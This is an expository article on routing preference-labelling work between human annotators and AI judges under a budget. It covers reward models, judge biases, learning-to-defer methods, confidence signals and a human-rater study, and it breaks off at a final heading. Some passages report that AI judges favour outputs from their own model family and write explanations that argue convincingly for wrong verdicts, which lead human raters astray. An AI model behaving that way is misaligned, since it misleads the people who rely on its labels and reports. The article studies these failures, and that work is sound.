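# Routing preference labels between human annotators and AI judges under a budget

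## Preference labels, human annotators and AI judges

Developers train language models partly on preference labels, which record which of two answers to a prompt is better. For some years, people supplied nearly all of these labels. Language models can now supply them far more cheaply, but they make different mistakes from people. Label routing uses a rule to decide which comparisons go to people and which go to a model. How well it works depends on how training uses the labels and on what mistakes each source makes.

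### What a label does in training

A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish, with every sentence starting with the letter g. One answer opens "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and follows the rule, while the other opens "In circles bright, the goldfish glides" and breaks it, so a short program could label the pair. Without the rule, the choice is a matter of taste, and a person or an AI judge has to read both poems and choose. Routing mostly deals with pairs of this second kind, which no program can label.

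"Better" here means better than the other answer, so a label can be useful even when both answers are wrong. Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer an answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but trainers commonly reduce the rating to A or B.

The usual way to turn labels into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and sets

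P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a lead of one point, and 88% for a lead of two points.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs this score. Developers fit it to many labelled pairs by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower, so training pushes the scores towards the order in the label, even when the label is wrong. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

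Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO uses the same labels as reward-model training, so it inherits the same errors.

### AI judges and how to score them

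An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to label preference pairs. It receives the prompt, the two answers and instructions about what counts as better, and returns A, B or sometimes a tie. In early systems, developers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "A" and "B". According to Lambert, the model now more commonly writes out its reasoning before giving its label.

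A judge's written reasoning is poor evidence that its verdict is right. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. Readers tried to work out the verdicts from a sample of the judges' explanations, without seeing the answers. When the judge had disagreed with the human label, readers recovered the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human one from 2%. Most of these explanations therefore argued clearly for the wrong answer.

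The simplest measure of a judge is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer as a person. Raw agreement flatters a judge when one side wins most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement follows from how often each party picks each option. A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

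In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from two versions of a model on 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes allotted to each judgment. GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with the expert majority at similar rates, 75.3% and 73.9%, but their agreement differed more after correcting for chance (κ = 0.44 and 0.27). Claude-4-Sonnet reached 50.0% agreement (κ = 0.08).

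GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini-2.5-Pro have nearly the same raw agreement with the experts. But the experts preferred the fine-tuned version's plans in 70% of their judgments, so a judge that always picked that version would agree with them about 70% of the time and have a kappa of zero. Gemini-2.5-Pro came closer to doing this, choosing the fine-tuned version in 80% of comparisons on the full test set, against 62% for GPT-5-Thinking. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 56% for GPT-5-Thinking. The error margins for these two judges are wide, roughly nine points on agreement and 0.2 on kappa, so I wouldn't rely much on their ranking. All three models also date from 2025.

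An AI judge's rate of agreement with people needs a baseline, which is usually how often two people agree with each other. *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, reports that its automated grader agrees with experts 66% of the time, while experts agree with one another 71% of the time. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asks an easier question, whether an answer breaks a stated rule, and reports 86.7% agreement between judge and person and 88.9% between two people.

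Agreement between human experts is a benchmark, though, that a judge can exceed. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that experts err independently and equally often. Two experts who are each right with probability p then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 71% agreement implies that each is right about 82% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore agree with one such expert 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 66% of the time would be right about 75% of the time, so a gap of five points in agreement corresponds to a gap of nearly eight points in accuracy.

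Agreement also depends on whether the judge is compared with one person or several. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a judge matched the majority of three raters on 81.3% of 400 pairs of dementia-care dialogue (κ = 0.64). A majority is steadier than a single rater, so a judge can agree with it more often. If the judge and raters are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, the judge agrees with a single rater on 68% of pairs and with a majority of three on 74%. *PRIMEAPE* has only one annotator per pair, so it is impossible to tell how much of its disagreement comes from the annotators.

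### Noise and bias

People disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden and picked the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, with only 29 slight preferences, but the researchers considered slight preferences too unstable for testing models and dropped them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a related problem in two public datasets, where the same annotator sometimes gave scores 15 or more points apart to items close in meaning.

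AI judges' errors are more systematic than human annotators', and the best-studied example is the effect of answer order. Mikhailov and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders. On average, the judges chose the answer shown first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and the answer shown second both times in 4.2%. Swapping the answers changed about a third of all verdicts, but only about 13% for the most consistent judges.

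The judges also picked the longer answer more often than people did, in 64.9% of comparisons against 60.2%. On overall quality, the gap grew to 9.1 points when one answer was at least twice as long as the other. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Mikhailov and colleagues examined twelve pairings of a judge with a model from its own family, and in nine of them the judge favoured the related model by 5 to 11 points.

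Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI preference data is low-noise and high-bias. Noise means errors that vary in direction from one label to the next, and bias means errors that go the same way each time.

Collecting several labels for the same pair reduces random error but not bias. If each annotator picks the better answer with probability 70%, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. But if an AI judge picks the worse of two answers because of its preference for longer answers, asking it nine times produces the same wrong label nine times. For numerical ratings, the average of n independent ratings with bias b and variance s² has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n, so more ratings shrink only the s²/n term.

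Something similar happens in training even when each pair has a single label. Suppose annotators flip 20% of labels at random. An answer that people truly prefer 90% of the time then wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. The reward model learns a smaller gap between the two answers, but with enough data it still ranks them correctly. If the errors all favour long answers, the reward model learns to reward length, and more data of the same kind reinforces this bias.

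Using several different judges helps less than one might hope, because their mistakes overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran nine models from seven families on items that 100 people had each labelled. Most of the items asked whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli measured the correlation between the judges' errors and converted it into a number of independent votes:

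effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise it above about 2.6. On RewardBench, a preference task, the result was 2.0. Human annotators came out at between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three language datasets, so their errors overlap too, but much less.

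Unanimity among judges is therefore weak evidence that a label is right. On the main dataset, the nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed, whereas equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never have been wrong. Mikhailov and colleagues found the same pattern on preference pairs. In 8.9% of comparisons, their five best judges all agreed on a verdict that the annotator had rejected, and a majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone.

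Lambert's rule needs two qualifications. First, a developer can easily reduce a judge's position bias by showing it each pair in both orders and discarding verdicts that change, but there is no equivalent swap for length or style. Second, human labels are only relatively "low-bias". Lambert also warns that annotators reward flattery, long answers and particular formatting. A person who picks the longer answer 60% of the time may be biased or may be right. Some of what looks like noise between annotators is also real difference of opinion, which a majority vote would erase.

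### From human feedback to mixed schemes

Training on human comparisons took its modern form in 2017, in work on video games and simulated robots. Researchers then applied it to summarizing text and following instructions, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Lambert writes that, at first, people were the only workable source of reliable feedback.

In December 2022 Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method built on a written list of principles. A model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. A model then receives two answers and a principle and picks the answer that fits the principle better, and these choices serve as preference labels. The paper also introduced the name reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Anthropic used AI labels for harmlessness but kept human labels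 for helpfulness.

In 2023 UltraFeedback, the first prominent preference dataset labeled by a model, made AI labeling common in open research. Some early papers reported that AI labels could replace human ones entirely, but Lambert notes that the case for this was strongest when researchers tested only on chat. Later work found it better to send a set of difficult items to people and leave most of the data to AI. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix they use, though Lambert reports that the industry often regards human data as a major advantage.

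Human and AI preference labels can be combined in several ways. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) distinguishes averaging, which combines a human and an AI rating of the same item, from routing, which gives each item to one or the other according to their predicted reliability. A third option is to mix datasets that were labelled separately, as Anthropic did when people labelled helpfulness and a model labelled harmlessness.

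Suppose a budget covers 200 human labels for 1,000 preference pairs. With averaging, 200 pairs get both a human label and a judge label, and the other 800 get only the judge's. With mixed datasets, people label 200 pairs chosen for reasons other than improving on the judge's labels, perhaps by topic, and the judge labels the rest. With routing, a router tries to find the 200 pairs where a human label would improve most on the judge's. Those are the sent items, the other 800 are the kept items, and the human share is 20%. The router must choose before anyone has seen the human labels.

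## The routing decision as a budget problem

Without the human labels, a router has to work with probabilities. Let a_i be the probability that the judge's label for item i is right, and h_i the probability that a person's label would be right. The judge labels every item at a cost of c_a each, each human label costs c_h, and the budget is B.

### The gain rule

The expected number of right labels is

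(sum of a_i over all items) + (sum of h_i − a_i over the sent items).

Routing changes only the second sum, so the gain from sending item i to a human is h_i − a_i. Judging all N items with the AI costs N × c_a, which leaves enough for (B − N × c_a) / c_h human labels. The best plan is to rank the items by gain and send them in descending order until the money runs out or the next item's gain is negative. This is best because replacing a sent item with an unsent one that has a larger gain raises the expected number of correct labels without changing the cost.

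If some human labels cost more than others, the ranking should use gain per dollar. A pair of short answers with a gain of 0.20 for $1 comes before a pair of long reports with a gain of 0.30 for $3, because three such short pairs yield 0.60 for the same $3. Ranking this way can leave a few dollars unspent, which hardly matters when each label costs a small part of the budget.

In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved a version of the rule that also covers other measures of error. For a fixed model and a cap on the human share, the best policy sends an item to a person when the model's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than some nonnegative threshold.

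### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 1,000 preference pairs and $110 to spend on labels. An AI label costs $0.01 and a human label costs $1, so the developer can have the AI judge label every pair for $10 and spend the remaining $100 on human labels for 100 of them.

| Group | Pairs | Judge right | Person right | Gain per sent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 95% | 88% | −0.07 |
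| Hard | 200 | 60% | 80% | +0.20 |
| Very hard | 100 | 55% | 58% | +0.03 |

| Plan | Human labels | Cost | Right labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0 | $10 | 84.0% |
| People alone | 1,000 | $1,000 | 83.4% |
| Send 100 pairs at random | 100 | $110 | 83.9% |
| Send the 100 pairs where the judge is weakest | 100 | $110 | 84.3% |
| Send 100 hard pairs | 100 | $110 | 86.0% |
| Send all hard and very hard pairs | 300 | $310 | 88.3% |

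Sending pairs to people at random is slightly worse than sending none, because 70 of the 100 are easy pairs on which people do worse than the judge. Spending $100 on the judge's weakest pairs buys only three extra correct labels, because people find those pairs almost as difficult. Spending the same $100 on the hard group buys 20, because people have a larger advantage over the judge there.

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied cascades, in which a cheap model passes some items to an expensive one. Their mathematics also applies when the second source is a person. They showed that ranking items by the first source's chance of being right is optimal when it gives the same order as ranking by gain. This happens, for example, when the second source is equally accurate on every item. If people were right on 80% of pairs in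 every group, the very hard pairs would have the largest gain, 0.25, and the developer should send those to people.

The ranking can fail when the second source is a specialist, good at some items and poor at others. It can also fail when some items, such as the very hard pairs, have labels so noisy that both sources are close to guessing. In the fact-checking experiment of *Human-AI Complementarity*, though, people did have an advantage where the AI was weak. On the 280 items where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time.

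Some routing schemes assume that human review helps most on the pairs the AI judge is most likely to get wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content-moderation policy that weighs the cost of a mistake against the cost of a human review, and assumes that reviewers catch every mistake sent to them. Under that assumption, sending a very hard pair to a human would fix 0.45 of a label on average, but in the example it fixes 0.03.

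Ranking by gain also shows what more money would buy. At $110, one more dollar buys 0.20 of a correct label. The hard pairs run out at $210, and from there to $310 a dollar buys only 0.03. Beyond $310, the only pairs left are ones where people do worse than the judge. The gain from one more dollar is called the shadow price of the budget. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) shows that a similar price can be used to route every item, by subtracting a fixed amount from each source's expected accuracy and giving the item to the source with the higher remainder.

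Their constraint is stricter than a budget, since each source must handle a set share of the items. If the developer had promised annotators 400 pairs, 100 easy pairs would also have to go to them, and accuracy would fall from 88.3% to 87.6%.

The budget can also pay for second opinions. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) divided doctors' effort unevenly, assigning several doctors to some eye photographs and none to others. In detecting diabetic eye disease, doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm 4%, while the best split between them reached about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs, which freed doctors to examine the rest.

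Collecting more than one human label per pair would also help in the invented example. If people err independently, a majority of three is right on 89.6% of hard pairs, against 80% for one person. The two extra labels cost $2 and raise the expected number of correct labels by 0.096, or 0.048 per dollar. So once every hard pair has one human label, buying two more for a hard pair adds more correct labels per dollar than buying a first label for a very hard pair.

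### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

Average accuracy does not show whether people and the judge make the same mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measure the differences as opportunity, the share of items where people are right and the AI is wrong, and risk, the share where the AI is right and people are wrong.

An oracle router is an imaginary router that picks a right label whenever either source has one. It fails only when both are wrong, so:

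- judge's accuracy = both right + risk
- people's accuracy = both right + opportunity
- oracle router's accuracy = both right + risk + opportunity

The oracle router's accuracy equals the judge's accuracy plus the opportunity, and it also equals people's accuracy plus the risk. Its gain over the better source is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, which is the opportunity when the judge is better and the risk when people are. For example, Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% and a risk of 15.5% on their safety tasks, so their oracle router would gain 12.7 points over the judge.

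A real router's accuracy equals the judge's accuracy, plus the opportunity it captures by replacing wrong AI labels with right human ones, minus the risk it incurs by replacing right AI labels with wrong human ones.

Preference labels have only two values, ties aside, so when a person and the judge disagree, exactly one of them is right. Opportunity and risk therefore add up to the rate of disagreement, and the smaller of the two is at most half of that rate. If people and a judge disagree on 20% of pairs, no router can beat the better source by more than 10 percentage points. A developer can calculate this limit without knowing any of the correct labels.

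The oracle router gives a loose upper bound on accuracy, because it gets credit for lucky labels that no real router could predict. Suppose two sources label pairs by tossing separate coins. Each is right half the time, and at least one is right 75% of the time, so the oracle router scores 75%, although no real router could do better than 50%. In the invented example, if errors are independent within each group, the opportunity is 12.1% and the oracle router reaches 96.1%. The gain rule reaches only 88.3%, even though it uses the exact accuracy of both sources in every group.

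Correlated errors lower the ceiling. Let C be the share of items on which both sources are wrong, minus the share expected if their errors were independent. Then

opportunity = people's accuracy × judge's error rate − C,

risk = judge's accuracy × people's error rate − C.

If the accuracies of the judge and the person are fixed, each additional mistake they share leaves one fewer judge error that the person could correct and one fewer human error that the judge could correct.

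If each source is right 80% of the time and φ is the correlation between their errors, opportunity and risk both equal 0.16 × (1 − φ). The oracle router is right 96% of the time when the errors are independent, but only 80% when they coincide completely. Shi and colleagues found correlations of 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models. At those values, the oracle router would be right 89.4% of the time with a person and a model, and 86.4% with two models, so a person could add more to the judge than a second, equally accurate model could.

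### Learning to defer

In practice nobody knows a_i and h_i. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that trains the routing decision from past items for which the right label and a person's label are both available. It grew out of rejection learning, where a model can decline to answer and pays a fixed penalty for doing so. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the loss of whoever decides next. In simplified form, training minimises

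the sum over items of (1 − s_i) × (model's loss on item i) + s_i × (person's loss on item i),

where s_i is 1 if the item goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. Rejection learning is the special case in which the person's loss is the same on every item. Madras and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. A rejection rule would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the call despite its uncertainty.

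In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) defined the loss as the probability that the model keeps an item and gets it wrong, plus the probability that it sends an item to a person and the person gets it wrong. The best rule under this loss sends an item when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right, which is the gain rule when human labels are free.

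An error count moves in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot minimise it directly. Mozannar and Sontag therefore built a smooth substitute. For preference pairs, the network would have three outputs, "A", "B" and "send", with probabilities that add up to 1. The loss on one item is

−log p(right label) − m × log p(send),

where m is 1 if the person labelled the item correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term raises the probability of the right label. The second raises the probability of sending, but only on items that the person got right.

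On a hard pair where A has a 60% chance of being the better answer and the person has an 80% chance of choosing correctly, the expected loss is lowest when the network gives 0.33 to A, 0.22 to B and 0.44 to sending the pair to the person, so it sends the pair. On an easy pair where those chances are 95% and 88%, it gives 0.51 to the better answer and 0.47 to sending, so it keeps the pair. Mozannar and Sontag proved that reaching the lowest possible loss always leads to the best decision if the network can represent any function. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) still presents the same loss.

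This method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. The obvious alternative is to train the most accurate classifier possible and then send a person the items on which its confidence falls below a threshold, but this ignores how accurate the person is on those items. A better version also trains a model of the person's accuracy and compares its estimate with the classifier's confidence, but the classifier is still trained without regard to who will handle which items.

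Mozannar and Sontag use an example with two groups of data to show why it matters to train the classifier and the deferral rule together. The person labels the larger group perfectly. The classifier can only separate labels with a straight line, which could work well in the smaller group but cannot work in the larger one. If the classifier is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups at once and probably fits neither well. Training it with the deferral rule lets it fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person. Okati and colleagues also proved that a model that is best at labelling every item is usually no longer best once people label some of them, because it was trained partly to fit items it will never label.

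The measured benefit of joint training varies a lot. In 200 simulated datasets of the two-group kind, it beat the comparison of confidences by 6.4 points on average when it used a variant of the loss that does not train the classifier toward the right label on items the person got right. With the standard loss, it did no better than the comparison. On small photographs with a simulated expert, joint training was about one point better on average, and much better with only 2,000 training images (70.1% against 62.3%). On hate-speech detection, the two methods were about equal.

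Joint training therefore seems to help most when the classifier is too simple for the task or data is scarce. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) supports this with a proof that, given suitable model families and unlimited data, the worst-case loss from training in stages is at most the router's complexity divided by the classifier's. If the classifier is a hundred times as complex, the loss is at most one percentage point of accuracy. Training in stages can also use items that no person has labelled, because the first stage trains only the classifier. The guarantees for joint training do not always hold in practice. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent findings that loss functions of this type can underfit, meaning that the network fails to learn even its training data well.

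For preference labels, the classifier is the AI judge, often a large ready-made model. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that retraining such a model is often too expensive. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) describes a family of two-stage methods that freeze the predictor and train only the router. The router then has to predict the gain. Jitkrittum and colleagues suggest scoring each training item +1 if only the second source was right, −1 if only the first was right and 0 otherwise, then training a small model to predict the score. The average score for a given kind of item is its gain.

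Those training items also need human labels, which come out of the same budget. If the developer in the invented example spent the whole $100 on a random sample, it would contain about 20 hard pairs and 10 very hard ones. Even if the developer knew every right answer and errors were independent, the estimated gains for the two groups would have standard errors of about 14 and 22 points, while the true gains are 20 and 3. The developer could easily pick the wrong group, and would have no money left to act on the result. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses this cost and reports that deferral rules can perform well with far fewer expert labels in training. The router's cost per item also falls if the developer can reuse it on later batches.

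### What counts as right, and what a right label is worth

Everything above depends on a reference label that defines "right". In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the reference came from high-quality raters, so a person's measured accuracy was their agreement with better raters. As in training, random mistakes in the reference do less damage than bias. If every reference label has the same 10% chance of being wrong, whatever either source chose, every measured gain shrinks to 80% of its true size and the ranking stays the same. But if the people who write the reference labels like long answers as much as the annotators do, h_i comes out too high and the router sends too many items to annotators. On contested items, informed people do not agree on a reference, so the gain has no clear meaning.

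The probability h_i should describe the person who will label the item, not a majority vote, which is usually right more often. A person's accuracy also changes over time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets accuracy vary with how much work a person has already done, and the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* improved with practice. A router that sends people only difficult pairs may raise or lower their accuracy.

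The gain rule also treats all right labels as equally valuable. But when the labels are used to train a model, preferring a dangerous answer to a safe one could do much more harm than mislabelling two nearly identical answers. A developer could multiply each gain by a weight for the label's importance. In the invented example, the very hard pairs would move to the top of the ranking if a right label there were worth seven times as much as one on a hard pair, since 7 × 0.03 is 0.21, slightly more than the hard pairs' 0.20.

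Such weights are hard to find. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, correcting a wrong label changes the slope of the loss with respect to the score difference by exactly 1, whatever scores the reward model gives. But the effect on other pairs varies. Correcting a pair that resembles thousands of others can shift the scores of all of them, while correcting an unusual pair may affect little else.

Some recent work chooses labels by how much they improve a final estimate, instead of maximizing the number of correct labels. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) does this for a budget that can buy different kinds of human judgment. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives the best probability of labelling each pair under a budget, with lower probabilities for expensive pairs. However, it aims to compare language models precisely, and the best pairs for that may not be the best for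 training a reward model.

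## Routing by the judge's own confidence

The gain rule needs an estimate of how likely the judge's label is to be right. The cheapest estimate is the judge's own confidence, a number that the judge gives or that a developer computes from its outputs. The router keeps the judge's high-confidence labels and sends the other items to people. This method needs no trained router and at most a few hundred human labels.

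A judge's confidence is well calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the labels given with 80% confidence are right. It discriminates well if right labels tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a random right label has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge that is right on 80% of pairs and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, and its confidence doesn't help choose which pairs to send to humans.

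### Four signals

The simplest signal is stated confidence. The developer asks the judge to add a number to its label, from 0 for a guess to 1 for certainty.

Token probability comes from inside the model. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a raw score for every token it could write. If z_A and z_B are the scores of "A" and "B", then

P(A) = sigmoid(z_A − z_B),

the same function that the Bradley-Terry model applies to the scores of two answers. The confidence is the larger of P(A) and P(B). The developer needs access to these scores, which some commercial services do not give. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, also removed the request for an explanation from their prompt, so that the judge's first token would be its verdict.

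Because judges are sensitive to answer order, Badshah and colleagues compute the probability in both orders and average the two. Suppose the judge gives an answer a 95% chance of being better when it comes first and a 35% chance when it comes second. Averaging lowers the judge's confidence from 95% to 65%.

Agreement among repeated samples measures confidence using only the judge's labels. The developer runs the judge many times on the same item, with some randomness in its output, and counts how often the most common label appears. If 40 of 50 samples are A, the label is A and the confidence is 0.8. With five samples, the confidence can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

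Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced agreement among simulated annotators. The prompt shows the judge a few choices that one human annotator made on other pairs and asks it to predict that annotator's choice on the new pair. The developer repeats this with examples from several annotators and averages the probabilities:

confidence = the larger, over the labels A and B, of (1/N) × sum over annotators j of P(label | pair, examples from annotator j).

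With five annotators and five examples each, the judge runs five times per pair. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

Badshah and colleagues tested all of these signals on Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, using human-labelled pairs from two benchmarks.

| Signal | Runs per pair | AUROC on MT-Bench | AUROC on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
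| Token probability, one order | 1 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Token probability, both orders | 2 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Agreement among five samples | 5 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Agreement among five simulated annotators | 5 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Stated confidence was no better than chance here, but that result depends heavily on the model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) asked recent commercial models to state a probability for each label. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the AUROC was 0.89 on RewardBench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder set of pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A developer should measure this signal on the judge in use, since results from older models may no longer apply.

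Repeated sampling also did badly in the table, but it worked well in *Human-AI Complementarity*, which drew 50 samples per item and ran separate web searches for each. Drawing more samples allows finer distinctions in confidence, and the separate searches may have made samples disagree more often when the evidence was mixed. However, repeated sampling does not expose bias, because a judge that makes the same mistake in all 50 samples gets a confidence of 1.

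It is unclear how much of the benefit of simulated annotators comes from imitating people. With GPT-4-turbo on a set of chatbot answers, they achieved an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for token probability. But when Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with random ones, AUROC was still 0.71. On summaries, random choices barely raised AUROC (from 0.731 to 0.734), and real ones raised it slightly (to 0.755). Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging over several different prompts. Badshah and colleagues tested a coarser version that counts the simulated annotators' votes instead of averaging their probabilities.

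Averaging over both orders most helps judges that reverse their verdict while reporting high confidence. Li and colleagues found that it raised AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it made almost no difference for JEV, a commercial judge that rarely reverses a confident verdict.

### The threshold rule

The router keeps the AI label if the judge's confidence in it is above a threshold t, and otherwise sends the item to people. A developer with a fixed budget can sort the items by confidence and send people as many of the lowest-confidence items as the budget allows, which sets t. A developer with an accuracy target has to find t from items that people have already labelled.

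Unlike the gain rule, this rule doesn't account for human annotators' accuracy, so it works best when the judge's accuracy falls faster than theirs as the judge's confidence drops.

Keeping only labels with confidence above 0.9 does not ensure that 90% of them are right. Jung and colleagues tested this approach with GPT-4-turbo in 1,000 random splits of their data. On summaries of Reddit posts, the kept labels reached a 90% accuracy target in only 42% of the splits. On chatbot answers, they reached an 85% target in 0.1% of the splits.

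The same confidence can also correspond to different error rates on different datasets. When its confidence averaged over both orders was at least 0.9, JEV was wrong on 1.8% of RewardBench pairs and 5.7% of JudgeBench pairs.

### A test with human raters

*Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, tested the threshold rule with human raters, who judged whether sentences from Gemini answers were factually accurate rather than which answers they preferred. Three specially trained raters supplied the reference label for each sentence. Factual accuracy can usually be looked up, so the results may not carry over to preference pairs that depend on taste.

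The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the label, and its share of the remaining outputs became the confidence score. Separately, 475 crowdworkers rated the sentences without AI help, giving about 5.5 ratings per sentence.

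The AI labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a single crowdworker and 80.6% for the crowdworkers' majority vote. An appendix gives the majority vote's accuracy as 84.7%, still below the AI's. With the threshold at 0.62, people labelled 280 sentences (14.6%), and the combined labels were 89.3% accurate.

The whole gain comes from people's advantage on the sent items, mentioned earlier (71.3% against the AI's 60.5%):

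280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 percentage points.

That is about 30 more correct labels. The 280 sent items took roughly 1,540 ratings at 5.5 each, or about 50 ratings per extra correct label. This is two hours of work at the crowdworkers' average pace. A single rating per item would have cost less, but it would have reduced the gain to 1.0 point, based on a later round in which individual raters working without help were right on 67.3% of the sent items.

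The researchers chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same 1,918 sentences, so the 89.3% is probably a little too high. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### Helping people with the sent items

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with the items that were difficult for it. They compared nine forms of help with no help, using separate raters for each of the ten conditions, about 72 on average. Some raters saw only the AI's search results, with or without the quotations it had selected. Others also saw some combination of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. One group saw a "debate" consisting of two full outputs, one with the case for the sentence being accurate and one with the case against.

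| What raters saw | All sent items | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these items. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the AI was right, did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong, and was the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy over all the sent items. Search results without selected quotations made little difference (68.7%), and the debate group did slightly worse than the group with no help (64.9%), though that difference could be due to chance.

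Raters trusted the AI too much even though every form of help came with a warning that it could mislead. Even when raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on the items it had got wrong.

In a larger round with evidence alone, the majority of raters was right on 84.5% of the items sent to them, and accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% for unassisted raters came from the first round. Practice may therefore explain part of the two-point difference.

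The next round supports that explanation. Individual raters working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set. Combining their majority labels with the AI's gave 90.3%, and adding evidence gave 90.5%, so the benefit of evidence had almost disappeared. Showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the items sent to them from 74.1% to 70.0%. A routing threshold chosen for beginners may also send raters too few items once they have had practice.

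### Thresholds with a guarantee

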